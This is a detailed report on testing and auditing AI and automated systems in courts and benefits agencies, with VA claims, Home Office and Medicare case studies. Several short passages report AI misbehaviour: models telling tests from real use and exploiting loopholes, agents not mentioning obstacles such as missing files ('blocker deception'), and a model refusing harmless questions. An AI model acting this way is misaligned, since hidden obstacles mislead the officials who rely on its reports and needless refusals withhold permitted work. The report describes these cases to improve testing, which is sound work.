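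An argument for direct ranking is that no list of questions covers everything. The judges included "any other circumstance" that would make delay worse. A model given the whole file might flag that a victim's visa expires before the likely trial date, even if nobody had thought to ask about visas. A court can keep this advantage by adding an open question about anything else that makes the case urgent and sending the answer to the judge with the page reference. To limit the harm from errors, this answer should be used only to prompt a review, never to lower a case's priority.

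For the Crown Court, extracting facts and applying rules is clearly better than direct ranking, because the tiers already exist, several of the criteria are factual, and a judge has to make the decision anyway. An agency with no written criteria would do better to write them first than to rank cases directly, because without them it can't tell whether a ranking is right.

### Past decisions and a visa triage system

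A court could also train a model on past listing decisions, but the model would learn how courts have behaved, including their mistakes. If courts used to bring trials forward when a lawyer kept telephoning the listing office, a model trained on those dates might learn to favour the kinds of case that have persistent lawyers. It might also learn each court's local habits, which the national framework is meant to replace. Records from before October 2026 are therefore poor examples of the new tiers, although they may be useful for predicting how long a trial will last.

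A well-known example of the risk is the "streaming tool" that the UK's Home Office used from 2015 to sort visa applications into green, amber and red. Officials gave red applications more scrutiny, so they took longer, and they were more likely to be refused. The colour depended partly on nationality, and the Home Office kept a secret list of nationalities that it treated as higher risk.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of the campaign group Foxglove. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results. Suppose, for example, that officials have refused 30% of applicants from one country and 10% from another. The tool sends more of the first group to the red stream, where officials look harder for reasons to refuse. That group's refusal rate then rises to 35%, which appears to justify the extra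 scrutiny. Inspectors had already warned that the tool could in effect end up making decisions that officials were supposed to make.

The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before the court heard the case, and promised to redesign it. It did not accept the legal arguments, and no judge ruled on whether the tool was unlawful. The case also did not establish how many people got a slower or worse decision because of the tool. It did reveal how the tool sorted applications and that nationality played a part, which the applicants had not been able to see.

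The streaming tool used fixed rules rather than general-purpose AI, and its history shows that fixed rules can be unfair. A rule that uses nationality will discriminate consistently, but lawyers could identify the rule and challenge it. If a general-purpose model had ranked the applications from their full text, nationality might have influenced the order through a name, a birthplace or the style of English. Detecting this would have required an experiment, such as changing only the nationality in a sample of files and comparing the rankings. In the EU, predicting an applicant's risk would also be profiling, which has legal consequences.

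### Exaggerated urgency and the right to ask for review

People who know that urgent cases go first have a reason to describe theirs as urgent. Some will exaggerate, and many will describe their situation as strongly as they can. In the example of the court that hears 10 cases a week, suppose one of the five ordinary cases each week is labelled urgent as a result. The court then has 7 cases labelled urgent each week and 3 places left for the other 4. After a year, an ordinary case without the label waits about 17 weeks instead of 13. If all five ordinary cases get the label, it no longer helps the court decide which cases to hear first.

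A general-purpose model could make this worse, because the phrase "catastrophic and irreversible harm" may raise a case's ranking more than a plain statement that the witness has dementia. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to write the stronger version. A good response, set out in the judges' guidance, is to ask for specific information instead of labels. A lawyer who says that delay will affect a witness should explain why. Software can help by extracting the diagnosis, the date and the supporting document, and ignoring the adjectives.

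Asking for proof also creates a problem, because a person with a lawyer can get a doctor's letter within days, while someone without a lawyer may not know that the court wants one. If missing evidence automatically means low priority, the system will again favour the better-prepared person. The court should ask for the missing document before it treats the case as ordinary.

Priority also changes, so people need a way to ask the court to reconsider it. In the Crown Court, the prosecution and defence must report anything they learn after the plea hearing that may affect the case's tier, and the judge can revise it. If a trial does not start because the court runs out of time, staff must return the case to a judge rather than choose a new date themselves. The judge must consider giving it greater priority or a fixed date, and a flexible trial should normally get a fixed date the second time.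 The duty to report changes falls on the parties, so a witness whose circumstances change generally has to tell the police or prosecutors and rely on them to pass the information on.

Asking for a review is also hard if nobody knows what determined the tier. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges that identifying the main factors behind their choice is often helpful, but it does not require reasons in every case. If software has extracted the facts, the court could send both sides a one-page list before the plea hearing and ask for corrections. In the burglary case, the list would include the entry "Witness travelling from abroad: not found". The prosecutor could then check with the two shop workers before the judge sets the tier.

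## Testing reliability before relying on a system

Asking the parties to correct a list of extracted facts works only if most of the list is right. If a fifth of the entries were wrong, lawyers would soon stop reading the list. An office therefore needs to know how often its software is right on the office's own documents before anyone relies on it.

### Choosing the cases

The office should draw its test cases at random from everything it received over the past year, including the poor scans and the forms that staff sent back. A manager who picks them by hand will probably pick too many tidy ones. The test should use each document as it arrived, since the copy in the case file may include later corrections.

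The office should also withhold some test cases from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the software to do well on those particular cases. Researchers who publish tests take the same precaution. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, but released only 112 of them.

The rarer the errors an office wants to rule out, the more cases it needs to check. If staff check 300 randomly chosen forms and find no mistakes, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%, but it can't be confident that the rate is much lower. This is because, if one form in 100 were wrong, the chance of picking 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. When a check finds no mistakes, dividing three by the number of cases gives a good estimate of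 this limit.

| Random cases checked, with no error found | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an error rate of 1% would mean about 31,000 wrong claims a year. A small court might reasonably accept the same rate for changes of address. If staff check 300 forms and find three errors, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

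Before seeing any test results, managers should write down the highest error rate they would accept. Once an office has paid for a system and announced it, people will find reasons to accept a disappointing score.

### Agreeing on the right answers

Each test case needs a reference answer. Two experienced staff members should read the document without seeing the AI's output or each other's answers, and a third should settle any disagreement. If the first two each misread 2% of handwritten dates, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about four dates in 10,000. The real figure will be higher because both will sometimes misread the same ambiguous 5.

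Preparing an accurate answer key is slow, but an office can't measure a good system's error rate without one. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, software that makes mistakes on 1% of the forms will seem to make them on about 3%.

Even professional test writers get many questions or answers wrong at first. Kelly and colleagues started with 251 groups of questions that people could solve easily, but removed 115 after an audit found problems such as ambiguous wording, unclear pictures and incorrect answers. For *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean court tasks, three attorneys independently reviewed every item. The attorneys then met with the items' writer, and the team dropped any item they could not agree on.

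An office should keep cases with no clear answer in the test, because it will still have to process them when they arrive. It can give them the reference answer "unclear" and count how often the AI sends them to a person. It also needs reference answers for blank fields and written rules on what counts as correct, such as whether "St" matches "Street".

### From fields to whole forms

Suppliers usually quote per-field accuracy, which makes a system look more reliable than it will seem to the people whose forms it processes. If a form has 20 fields and the software gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so about 18 forms in every 100 contain at least one mistake. To get 99% of whole forms right, the software would need per-field accuracy of about 99.95%.

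This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one bad scan can cause errors in several fields. Suppose 1,000 such forms contain 200 wrong fields. If the errors are independent, about 180 forms are affected. If they are all on 50 faint faxes, four on each, only those 50 forms are affected and per-case accuracy is 95%. The office should therefore count the fully correct forms instead of estimating the number from the per-field score.

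The Department of Veterans Affairs has published accuracy figures for its disability claims both by issue and by whole claim. An issue is one element of a claim, such as a particular medical condition, and a single wrong issue makes the whole claim wrong. At the end of March 2026, the department was deciding over 94% of issues correctly but only 83.31% of whole claims, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. If every claim had three issues and each independently had a 94% chance of being right, about 83% of claims would be fully right, close to the department's figure. Claims with more issues could give the same result if errors were concentrated in difficult claims.

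The department had switched to scoring by issue. Sandra Flint, one of its senior benefits officials, defended the change to Congress, saying that the issue score shows staff where the problems are. With a claim score, she said, "if you get one wrong, the whole thing is wrong". The issue score is better for finding what to fix, but a veteran with three conditions wants all three decided correctly, so the department should publish the claim score as well.

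Both figures cover all of the department's claims processing, including the work of its human decision-makers, so they do not measure the accuracy of its AI. They also do not show how many of the errors changed what a veteran was paid.

### When defects are rare

Accuracy can be an even worse guide for software that looks for something unusual. Suppose a court receives 10,000 filings, and 100 of them have a defect that would justify returning them. The software flags 90 of those 100, but also 5% of the filings without one.

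| | Defective filings | Sound filings |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 |

The software is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 filings, so its accuracy is about 95%. It flags 90 of the 100 defective filings, so its recall is 90%. But only 90 of the 585 filings it flags are defective, so its precision is about 15%. Software that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy, 99%, but would be useless because it would miss every defective filing.

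Whether 15% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged filing. If a clerk looks at each one, it is acceptable, because the court finds most of its defects by checking 585 filings instead of 10,000. If the software returns flagged filings automatically, 495 people get a sound filing back and some may miss a deadline.

Precision also varies between offices. In a court where 2,000 of 10,000 filings were defective, the same software would correctly flag 1,800 and wrongly flag 400, for a precision of 82%. A supplier could truthfully quote 82% to the first court, where the software's precision would be only 15%.

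Recall is harder to measure, because somebody has to look for defects among the filings the software did not flag. In the example, only 10 of those 9,415 filings are defective, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none. A better method is to collect a couple of hundred filings known to be defective, run them through the software and count how many it flags. Clerks will have caught most of these defects themselves, so the result may overstate recall for the kinds of defect they tend to miss.

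### The human baseline

The same test cases can show how accurate the staff are. If the office still has the data that clerks entered from those forms, it can score their entries against the reference answers. This is better than asking staff to repeat the work for a test, because people who know they are being scored will probably be more careful than usual. The office should also record how long the work takes.

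People make more mistakes on easy tasks than they might expect. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of the questions that later formed the core of their test. Even after the team removed questions that fewer than three of the four could solve, individual answers were right only 91% of the time. The team attributed all the wrong answers to human error rather than flaws in the questions. In an earlier set of questions, three out of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, an error similar to those clerks make when copying a case number.

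In the same study, people did best on questions about pictures, where models did worst, and people did worst on questions involving logic, calculation or following rules exactly. If clerical work follows the same pattern, a person and a model will often make different mistakes, and comparing their answers will reveal many of them.

Detecting a small difference from the baseline takes a large test. If clerks get 985 of 1,000 dates right and the software gets 980, the software's true accuracy may be anywhere from 1.6 percentage points lower than the clerks' to 0.6 points higher. Confirming a difference this small would take more than 5,000 forms. An office without time for that can use a smaller test to rule out a large drop in accuracy, then decide whether the hours saved are worth a small one.

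Without a baseline, disagreements about a system's reliability are often hard to settle. Margarita Devlin, another senior benefits official, told Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs' accuracy was the highest in two years. Representative Maxine Dexter replied that people who help veterans with claims in her district had the impression that errors were increasing, Government Executive reports. Both could be right, since neither statement compares similar claims with and without the AI tool.

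### Running the AI alongside staff

If the AI does well on old cases, the office should then run it on new ones as they arrive, while staff process the same cases as usual. The AI's output goes into a separate file, where it cannot affect any case and the staff doing the work cannot see it. Otherwise they might copy it, which would make comparing their work with the AI's worthless. An AI agent should not be able to send letters or change records during this period.

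Suppose the AI and the staff both process 5,000 forms and disagree on 400. Reviewers then examine the 400 and record which answer was right. They should also check a random 300 of the 4,600 forms on which the two agreed, because both can make the same mistake. If they find nothing wrong in those 300, as many as 46 of the 4,600 could still be wrong.

A live run also shows problems that old files cannot, such as a form that changed last week, a scanner fault or a Monday morning with three times the usual post. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that it has become more common for general-purpose models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. They are mainly concerned with dangerous capabilities, and there is little obvious reason why a model would read dates more carefully in a test. But a live run avoids the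 problem with little extra effort, because the documents and instructions are exactly the ones the model will get later.

The drawback of a trial run is that staff do all their old work plus the reviewing, and people in the queue see no benefit until it ends. A few weeks may be enough for software that handles address changes, but software that helps close benefit claims needs to be tested through at least one change in the forms or rules.

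### Repeating runs and changing the wording

A single run does not show whether the AI would give the same answer tomorrow. The office should process a few hundred of the test cases several times, and then again with the instructions reworded or the page scanned slightly crooked. Neither change should affect the answers. (Rankings can change in the same way, even if the cases in the queue stay the same.)

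Kelly and colleagues designed their November 2026 test to measure this kind of consistency. They wrote four versions of each question, with small differences such as other names or another layout, and ran each version six times on 18 recent models. Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total.

A few failures lower this score sharply. If a model answers a question correctly on five of its six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all correct is only one in three. The team multiplies the chances for the four versions together.

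The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on the strict score. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict score. The gap was much wider for some other strong models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on the strict score, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

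GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also show the limits of repeating a run. If its errors had occurred at random, it would have passed all 16 tries only about 70% of the time. It did better because it was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on a given version. Such a model would usually give the same wrong answer each time if it were run on the same form five times, so repetition would reveal few of its errors. Changing the wording or layout would reveal more, since most of the question groups that the leading models failed had only one troublesome version.

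A second supplier's model is also a less independent check than it sounds. Models from different companies often failed the same version of a question, and in one group 15 of the 18 models did.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged where something was in a picture or miscounted objects, and 40% of the failures were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. More computing time for reasoning barely helped on visual tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. An office with poor scans may benefit more from a better scanner than from a more expensive reasoning setting.

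These scores do not predict error rates on forms. The test includes only questions that some model had already failed, and many of its pictures are AI-generated scenes of objects such as coffee mugs and neon signs. An office also normally processes a form once, so single-try accuracy is closer to what a claimant would experience. The kinds of failure probably carry over to forms better than the percentages do. On a form, a tick beside the wrong box is an error of position, and a date with one wrong digit is a near miss that no format check will catch.

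*TriBench-Ko* shows why consistency should not be treated as accuracy. It tested 13 models on whether 1,414 statements about court documents were correct, and repeated some of the questions five times. One small model, A.X-3.1-Light, answered yes every time, so it was perfectly consistent but did no better than chance. The best model tested, GPT-5.4, almost always repeated its answer but was right only 92% of the time.

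### Omissions and unreported obstacles

A missing fact is harder to catch than a wrong date, because checkers have nothing in the summary to compare with the source. Detecting omissions was the weakest area in *TriBench-Ko*. GPT-5.4 usually recognised a summary that contained invented material, but when a summary left out something legally important, its accuracy was only 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model accepted a summary that gave the correct outcome of a case but left out the Supreme Court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view.

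The models in that test are no longer current, and the tasks, such as finding relevant precedents, are more legal than clerical. The models also judged summaries that people had prepared and did not write their own. The result is therefore a reason to test AI-written case summaries for omissions, but it has little bearing on copying names into a database.

The instruction itself can also cause omissions. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology reports that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening problem. The models almost always mentioned the life-threatening problem when asked to report all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned that problem in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. When asked to report only the nodule, all four models tested this way omitted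 the problem every time.

The models were arguably just following instructions, but Shin replies that people also miss things because a task tells them what to look for. For an office, the result matters more than the explanation, since most instructions for form processing are narrow. A clerk processing a housing claim would probably notice a covering letter that says bailiffs are coming on Friday, but a model told to extract 12 fields from the claim may not mention it.

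The experiment used invented medical texts and mostly older models. Results varied considerably between models, and one leading model continued to report the danger. The percentages therefore do not carry over to courts and agencies, but an office can use the same method by adding an urgent sentence to 50 test files and counting how often the AI reports it under the instructions staff will actually use. In a further trial with 24 scenarios, Shin had a separate model review each case under an open-ended instruction, and it recovered every omitted finding. An office that adds this kind of review should also count the false alarms.

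Agents can also fail by not reporting that something stopped them from doing the work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the problem, which the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception".

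This finding applies easily to clerical work. An agent that can't open a medical report may still mark the file as reviewed, and the official who decides the claim will assume the report was read. Since instructions helped in coding, an office should instruct the agent to list every document it could not open. The office should then include damaged and missing attachments in its test cases to check whether the agent lists them.

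The office can also give the agent impossible tasks, such as confirming a signature on a page that is not in the file, and count how often it reports success. This test matters more for an agent that can close a case by itself than for a model that only fills in fields.

### Testing groups of applicants separately

A system can have high average accuracy and still do badly on a minority of cases. Suppose 95% of an office's forms are typed and 5% are handwritten, and the software gets 99.5% of typed fields right but only 90% of handwritten ones. Its overall accuracy is about 99%. If each form has 20 fields and errors are independent, about 90% of typed forms will be entirely correct, compared with 12% of handwritten ones.

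If 5% of forms are handwritten, a random sample of 300 would include only about 15 of them, which is far too few. The office should draw extra cases from each group it is worried about, such as people who write by hand, use another language or have no lawyer. To rule out an error rate above 1% in a group, it needs about 300 cases from that group, all processed without error. It should also compare how often the software wrongly returns each group's forms, since a wrong return can do more damage than a misspelt street name.

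Some differences are easier to test with pairs of documents that are identical except for the applicant's name or nationality. *TriBench-Ko* used such pairs with court judgments. GPT-5.4 was right on 65% of the items that changed a person's gender, 90% of those that changed nationality, and 100% of those that changed social and economic status. These scores don't prove bias, because there were few items and the ones about gender may have been harder. An office can avoid the uncertainty about difficulty by scoring the original and the altered copy separately and comparing the scores.

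Comparing many groups can also produce false alarms. If an office compares 20 groups at 95% confidence and the software treats them all alike, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will seem to do worse. It makes sense to test that group again on fresh cases before drawing a conclusion.

### Retesting after every change

A test result applies only to the version that the office tested. Devlin told Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs updates its claims tool every six to eight weeks. With general-purpose AI, the supplier may make the change itself. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the researchers had to leave the older model out of their results. After the redirect, an office that had approved only the older model would have been using a model it had not tested.

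Changing a model's settings can matter as much as replacing the model. When Kelly and colleagues reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort, as somebody might do to cut costs, its strict score fell from 92% to 74%. The office should therefore retest after any change to the model, its settings, the instructions or the form.

Retesting takes much less work than the first test because the reference answers already exist. With 1,000 stored forms of 20 fields each, a computer can compare all 20,000 answers with the key, and staff need to look only at the new mistakes. They should do this even if the total score has improved. A new version that corrects 100 old errors and introduces 40 new ones is better overall, but all 40 could be in the date from which a benefit is payable.

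Each retest should include some recent cases with fresh reference answers, because the stored forms will become less representative as the office's work changes, and people may adjust the instructions to suit those forms. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance and to keep the old version running until the new one has passed the retest. Otherwise, an office that finds a serious fault in the new version will have to do the work by hand.

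## What audits of systems in use have found

Much of what outsiders know about automated claims work comes from auditors. The fullest record is from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where an independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), has twice checked samples of automated claims against the original documents. Neither system it examined was general-purpose AI.

### Blood-pressure summaries

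In December 2021 the department began using software at its office in Boise, Idaho, on claims from veterans who wanted a higher disability rating for high blood pressure. It chose this condition because the criteria are objective. The software searched medical records for blood pressure readings and medicines and listed them on a summary sheet. An official, called a rater, then decided the claim. Each sheet included a note that the sheet did not cover every source and that the rater had to search the others.

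VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) describes the search engine as rule-based, though the department said in its comments that language-processing models and text recognition extracted the information. The auditors first examined 30 of the 97 claims completed by May 2022 and found deficient sheets in 11 of them (37%). Managers replied that they had changed the search engine and encouraged the auditors to look again. Of 30 claims completed between June and September, 17 (57%) had deficient sheets. The samples are too small to establish firmly that the sheets got worse, but they show no sign of the improvement the managers expected.

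Some mistakes were crude. One sheet dated a reading 1 January 1902, almost 58 years before the veteran was born, and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. A rule comparing each date with the veteran's date of birth would have caught the wrong date.

Omissions were harder to notice. In another case, the sheet listed two readings from the same day, one of them high enough to support a higher rating. It left out a third reading from that day, which was in the medical records and was too low. The rater apparently relied on the sheet and raised the rating, although only one of the three readings supported the increase.

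Raters decided 16 of the 60 claims wrongly, or 27%. VA OIG attributes the wrong decisions mainly to inconsistent and unclear guidance rather than to the sheets. A leader of the automation project had emailed the Boise office that one blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, but the department's manual requires three readings at a medical examination. Raters told the auditors that they would decide automated and ordinary claims differently. The department's lawyers saw little legal risk in using a single reading, but according to a medical opinion, one was not enough. The department's own reviewers checked 35 automated claims that raters had decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correcting.

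The department's quality checks did not reveal the problem with the sheets either. Its staff reviewed 167 of the project's 183 sheets and reported 100% accuracy. A contractor later reviewed 37 sheets and found errors in all of them. Managers could not explain the difference, although one suggested that the internal reviewers lacked expertise in automation. The staff and the contractor may also have been checking different things. For example, a reviewer who checks only whether the listed readings are correct will pass a sheet that leaves one out.

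The department's ordinary quality reviews covered only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors in them. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because if 27% of decisions were wrong, three chosen at random would all be right about 39% of the time.

The department reported that these claims took 25 days with the software and 61 without it. But a manager acknowledged that automated claims might have been faster because staff gave them priority, an advantage that would disappear once every claim was automated.

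The department objected that the auditors had examined an early prototype. This is a fair point, and the error rates are weak evidence of how the tool performs today. The department also declined to tie its checks on the sheets to the accuracy of final decisions, because it saw no direct link between them. That reasoning is hard to accept, given the rater who apparently never saw the third reading. VA OIG closed all four recommendations as implemented between November 2024 and December 2025.

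A current general-purpose model would probably recognise an oxygen level, but it could still leave out a reading.

### Death benefits granted without staff

The system in the April 2026 review went further, because it could grant a claim without human involvement. When a veteran dies of a service-related injury or illness, the surviving spouse, children or parents may receive a monthly payment. The software extracts data from scanned death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets them all, the software grants it, authorises the payment and generates the decision letter. If it cannot grant a claim, it always passes the claim to staff rather than refusing it.

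VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 claims that the system granted between September 2023 and August 2024. Auditors drew half of the sample from claims in which high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death, because early tests had suggested that such claims were riskier. They weighted the results to represent all the grants.

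| Problem | Claims in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter does not describe the evidence properly | 145 | 7,166 |
| Letter leaves out findings in the claimant's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary lists disabilities in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
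| Payment is wrong | 9 | 418 |

Only the last row concerns money. The auditors found that the available evidence supported most of the grants, but WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) treats the defects as if they had ruined the claims themselves.

The estimated 418 wrong payments are about 5% of the grants. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on nine cases, and its 90% confidence range is 124 to 713. The auditors therefore reported a cautious minimum of 2%, worth at least $2.7 million. Their central estimate was $6.7 million, including both overpayments and underpayments. In some cases the system granted the benefit for a death unrelated to military service or did not verify that the claimant was eligible. In others it set the wrong start date or left out an allowance for a caregiver.

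The other defects vary in importance. A list in the wrong order on an internal document is unlikely to hurt anyone. Leaving out a favourable finding is more serious. A favourable finding is a fact the department has accepted, such as that military service caused the death, and officials must normally honour it in later reviews. A widow whose letter does not mention the finding may not know she can rely on it.

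Some of the defects were also common in human work. Department staff told the auditors that claims processors often used a short explanation too. The department dropped the requirement for a long one in March 2025, the month the auditors presented their findings. The auditors did not take a matching sample of claims processed by staff, so the review does not show whether the software made more mistakes than people.

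### The weaker checklist

The department uses different checklists to review the quality of automated and ordinary claims. For ordinary claims, reviewers check whether staff gathered the right evidence, summarised it fully and reached the right decision. For automated claims, they check whether the software extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and was right to grant the benefit. The checklist for automated claims does not cover favourable findings or require a thorough check of how the decision and letter describe the evidence, so a reviewer could complete it perfectly and still pass nearly every defective letter.

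In its reply, the department agreed to revise the automated checklist but insisted that it would never match the one for ordinary claims. It argued that the ordinary checklist is meant to find variation between people, which does not exist in software that applies fixed requirements. This is a good reason to review fewer automated letters, but not to leave their contents unchecked. The scans vary from claim to claim, even if the rules stay the same. All 160 decisions in the sample also described the evidence improperly, so a reviewer who compared even one of them with the requirements could have found the fault.

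The department also maintained that its automated decisions complied with the law, which sets no minimum number of favourable findings. But its own quality staff had agreed with the auditors about the errors.

Another dispute was about whether the system should work alone at all. The PACT Act required the department to explain to Congress how it would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The department's lawyers read these principles as aspirations, not binding rules. But the department did not tell Congress in its plan that software was already granting some death benefits without staff. According to FedScoop, an official assured Congress in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That may be accurate, because death benefits are a separate kind of claim, but a listener could easily conclude that the department made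 no fully automated decisions.

The auditors found errors similar to those in the main sample among 20 decisions from September and October 2025. The department planned to move the work to a new platform in April 2026 and correct the letters by the end of October. All three recommendations were still open in early May, according to VA OIG.

Because the system was rule-based, the same fault appeared in almost every case. If a general-purpose model wrote the letters, one letter might leave out the evidence and the next might describe it wrongly. An office would then have to read many more letters to estimate how often each fault occurred, and correcting one instruction might not fix every fault.

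Adding a person does not guarantee a better result. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) began with a complaint that a manager in Philadelphia was letting an employee "blindly" approve hundreds of disability decisions a day. Task & Purpose reported that the employee worked at 20 times the normal rate.

### Faster decisions and disputed accuracy

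The blood-pressure tool was an early form of Automated Decision Support, which the department classes as machine learning. The War Horse reports that the system now covers more than 170 of the department's diagnostic codes. According to Government Executive, it still gathers evidence for a rater, but it can also show on screen that a claim has met a requirement, such as having served near a certain coast. A rater might be more likely to accept a mistake there than a wrong reading in a list.

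The department has nearly halved its average processing time since January 2025. The tool probably contributed, because it works on evidence gathering, and FedScoop reported that about 80% of pending claims were at that stage in July. But the department also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and in 2025 it raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month. Nobody has published an estimate that separates these causes.

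Officials also credit the tools with better accuracy, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*, but The War Horse's figures make this hard to assess. The department decided around 97% of medical issues correctly in early 2022. That share fell to 90% by the end of 2024 and recovered to about 94% by spring 2026, against a target of 98%. The department was expanding its use of automation during both the fall and the recovery. Inexperienced new staff gradually learning the job would explain the pattern just as well.

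Jason Anderson, a former rater, told The War Horse that the tool let him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find evidence it had overlooked. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, said the department had incorrectly told some clients that they had used the wrong form. In *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026), a congresswoman passes on similar complaints from employees about incorrect information. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), a press investigation published in November, reports employees' accounts that the tool's mistakes can delay benefits or lead to wrongful denials.

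These accounts are good evidence that the mistakes happen, and an office could use them to choose test cases. They are weaker evidence that automation has made errors more common. Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, offers a rival explanation, the pressure to process claims quickly. A rater with too little time may miss evidence whether or not software prepared the file. The two causes could also combine, since a hurried rater is more likely to rely on the software's summary.

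Because the department reviews its own work, Debus would judge accuracy by how many appeals succeed or are sent back for another review. This would be a useful outside check, but it would miss veterans who accept a wrong decision, and the results would arrive months late. A senior official told Congress that about 11% of decisions led to an appeal and that this rate had stayed steady. A more direct test would give reviewers similar claims processed with and without the tool and not tell them which were which.

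The question will become more urgent if the department adopts general-purpose AI. The department expects such models to help with document intake, classification and even preliminary decisions, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors could trace a recurring fault in the death-benefit system to a rule, but Thomas warned that staff may find errors by general-purpose AI harder to detect because even a model's designers may not fully understand how it produced an answer.

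### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK's Home Office has tested general-purpose AI on asylum casework, with officials still deciding each claim. In a pilot, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 summarised transcripts of the interviews in which applicants explain why they fear returning home. Another tool searched official guidance on the applicants' home countries and summarised the relevant parts.

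According to the Home Office's own evaluation, published in 2025, the interview summaries saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case, and the search tool saved 37. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot. Fewer than half of the officials who used the summary tool thought it gave them correct information.

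For 1,000 interviews, these figures would mean about 380 hours saved and 90 faulty summaries. The 9% includes both missing references and inaccurate statements, which need different remedies. Software can detect missing references, which make a summary slower to check. Inaccurate statements can affect the decision, and an official has to go back to the transcript to find them. If doing that properly takes more than 23 minutes, the summary saves no time.

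Removing the faulty summaries was the right way to protect applicants, but it meant the pilot could not establish how often officials would have noticed a fault. The time saved is also not a measure of whether decisions were as good as before. The Home Office could test both without putting applicants at risk by having officials decide closed cases from a mixture of sound and faulty summaries.

GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, which would probably write fewer inaccurate summaries. Summarizing is also harder than extracting fields from a form, because an applicant may mention a threat once, in the middle of a long answer about something else, and a summary can easily leave it out.

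### Medicare's prior-authorisation trial

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring approval in advance. Since 1 January 2026, patients in six states have needed this approval for more than a dozen procedures, including some injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests. Yaver (2026) explains in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that AI assesses whether a treatment is clinically appropriate and fits Medicare's coverage rules.

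The agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, invited the companies to use AI and machine learning, which could mean anything from a classifier to a general-purpose model, so the trial does not test one kind of software. A human clinician must review every denial. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous".

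Nobody has published an audit of a random sample of requests. The main evidence is records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of them as evidence of widespread delays, denials and reports of harm to patients. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) adds more than 800 pages. The group campaigns for tighter limits on automated decisions, but the second batch includes CMS's own letters to the companies, which are harder to dismiss as advocacy.

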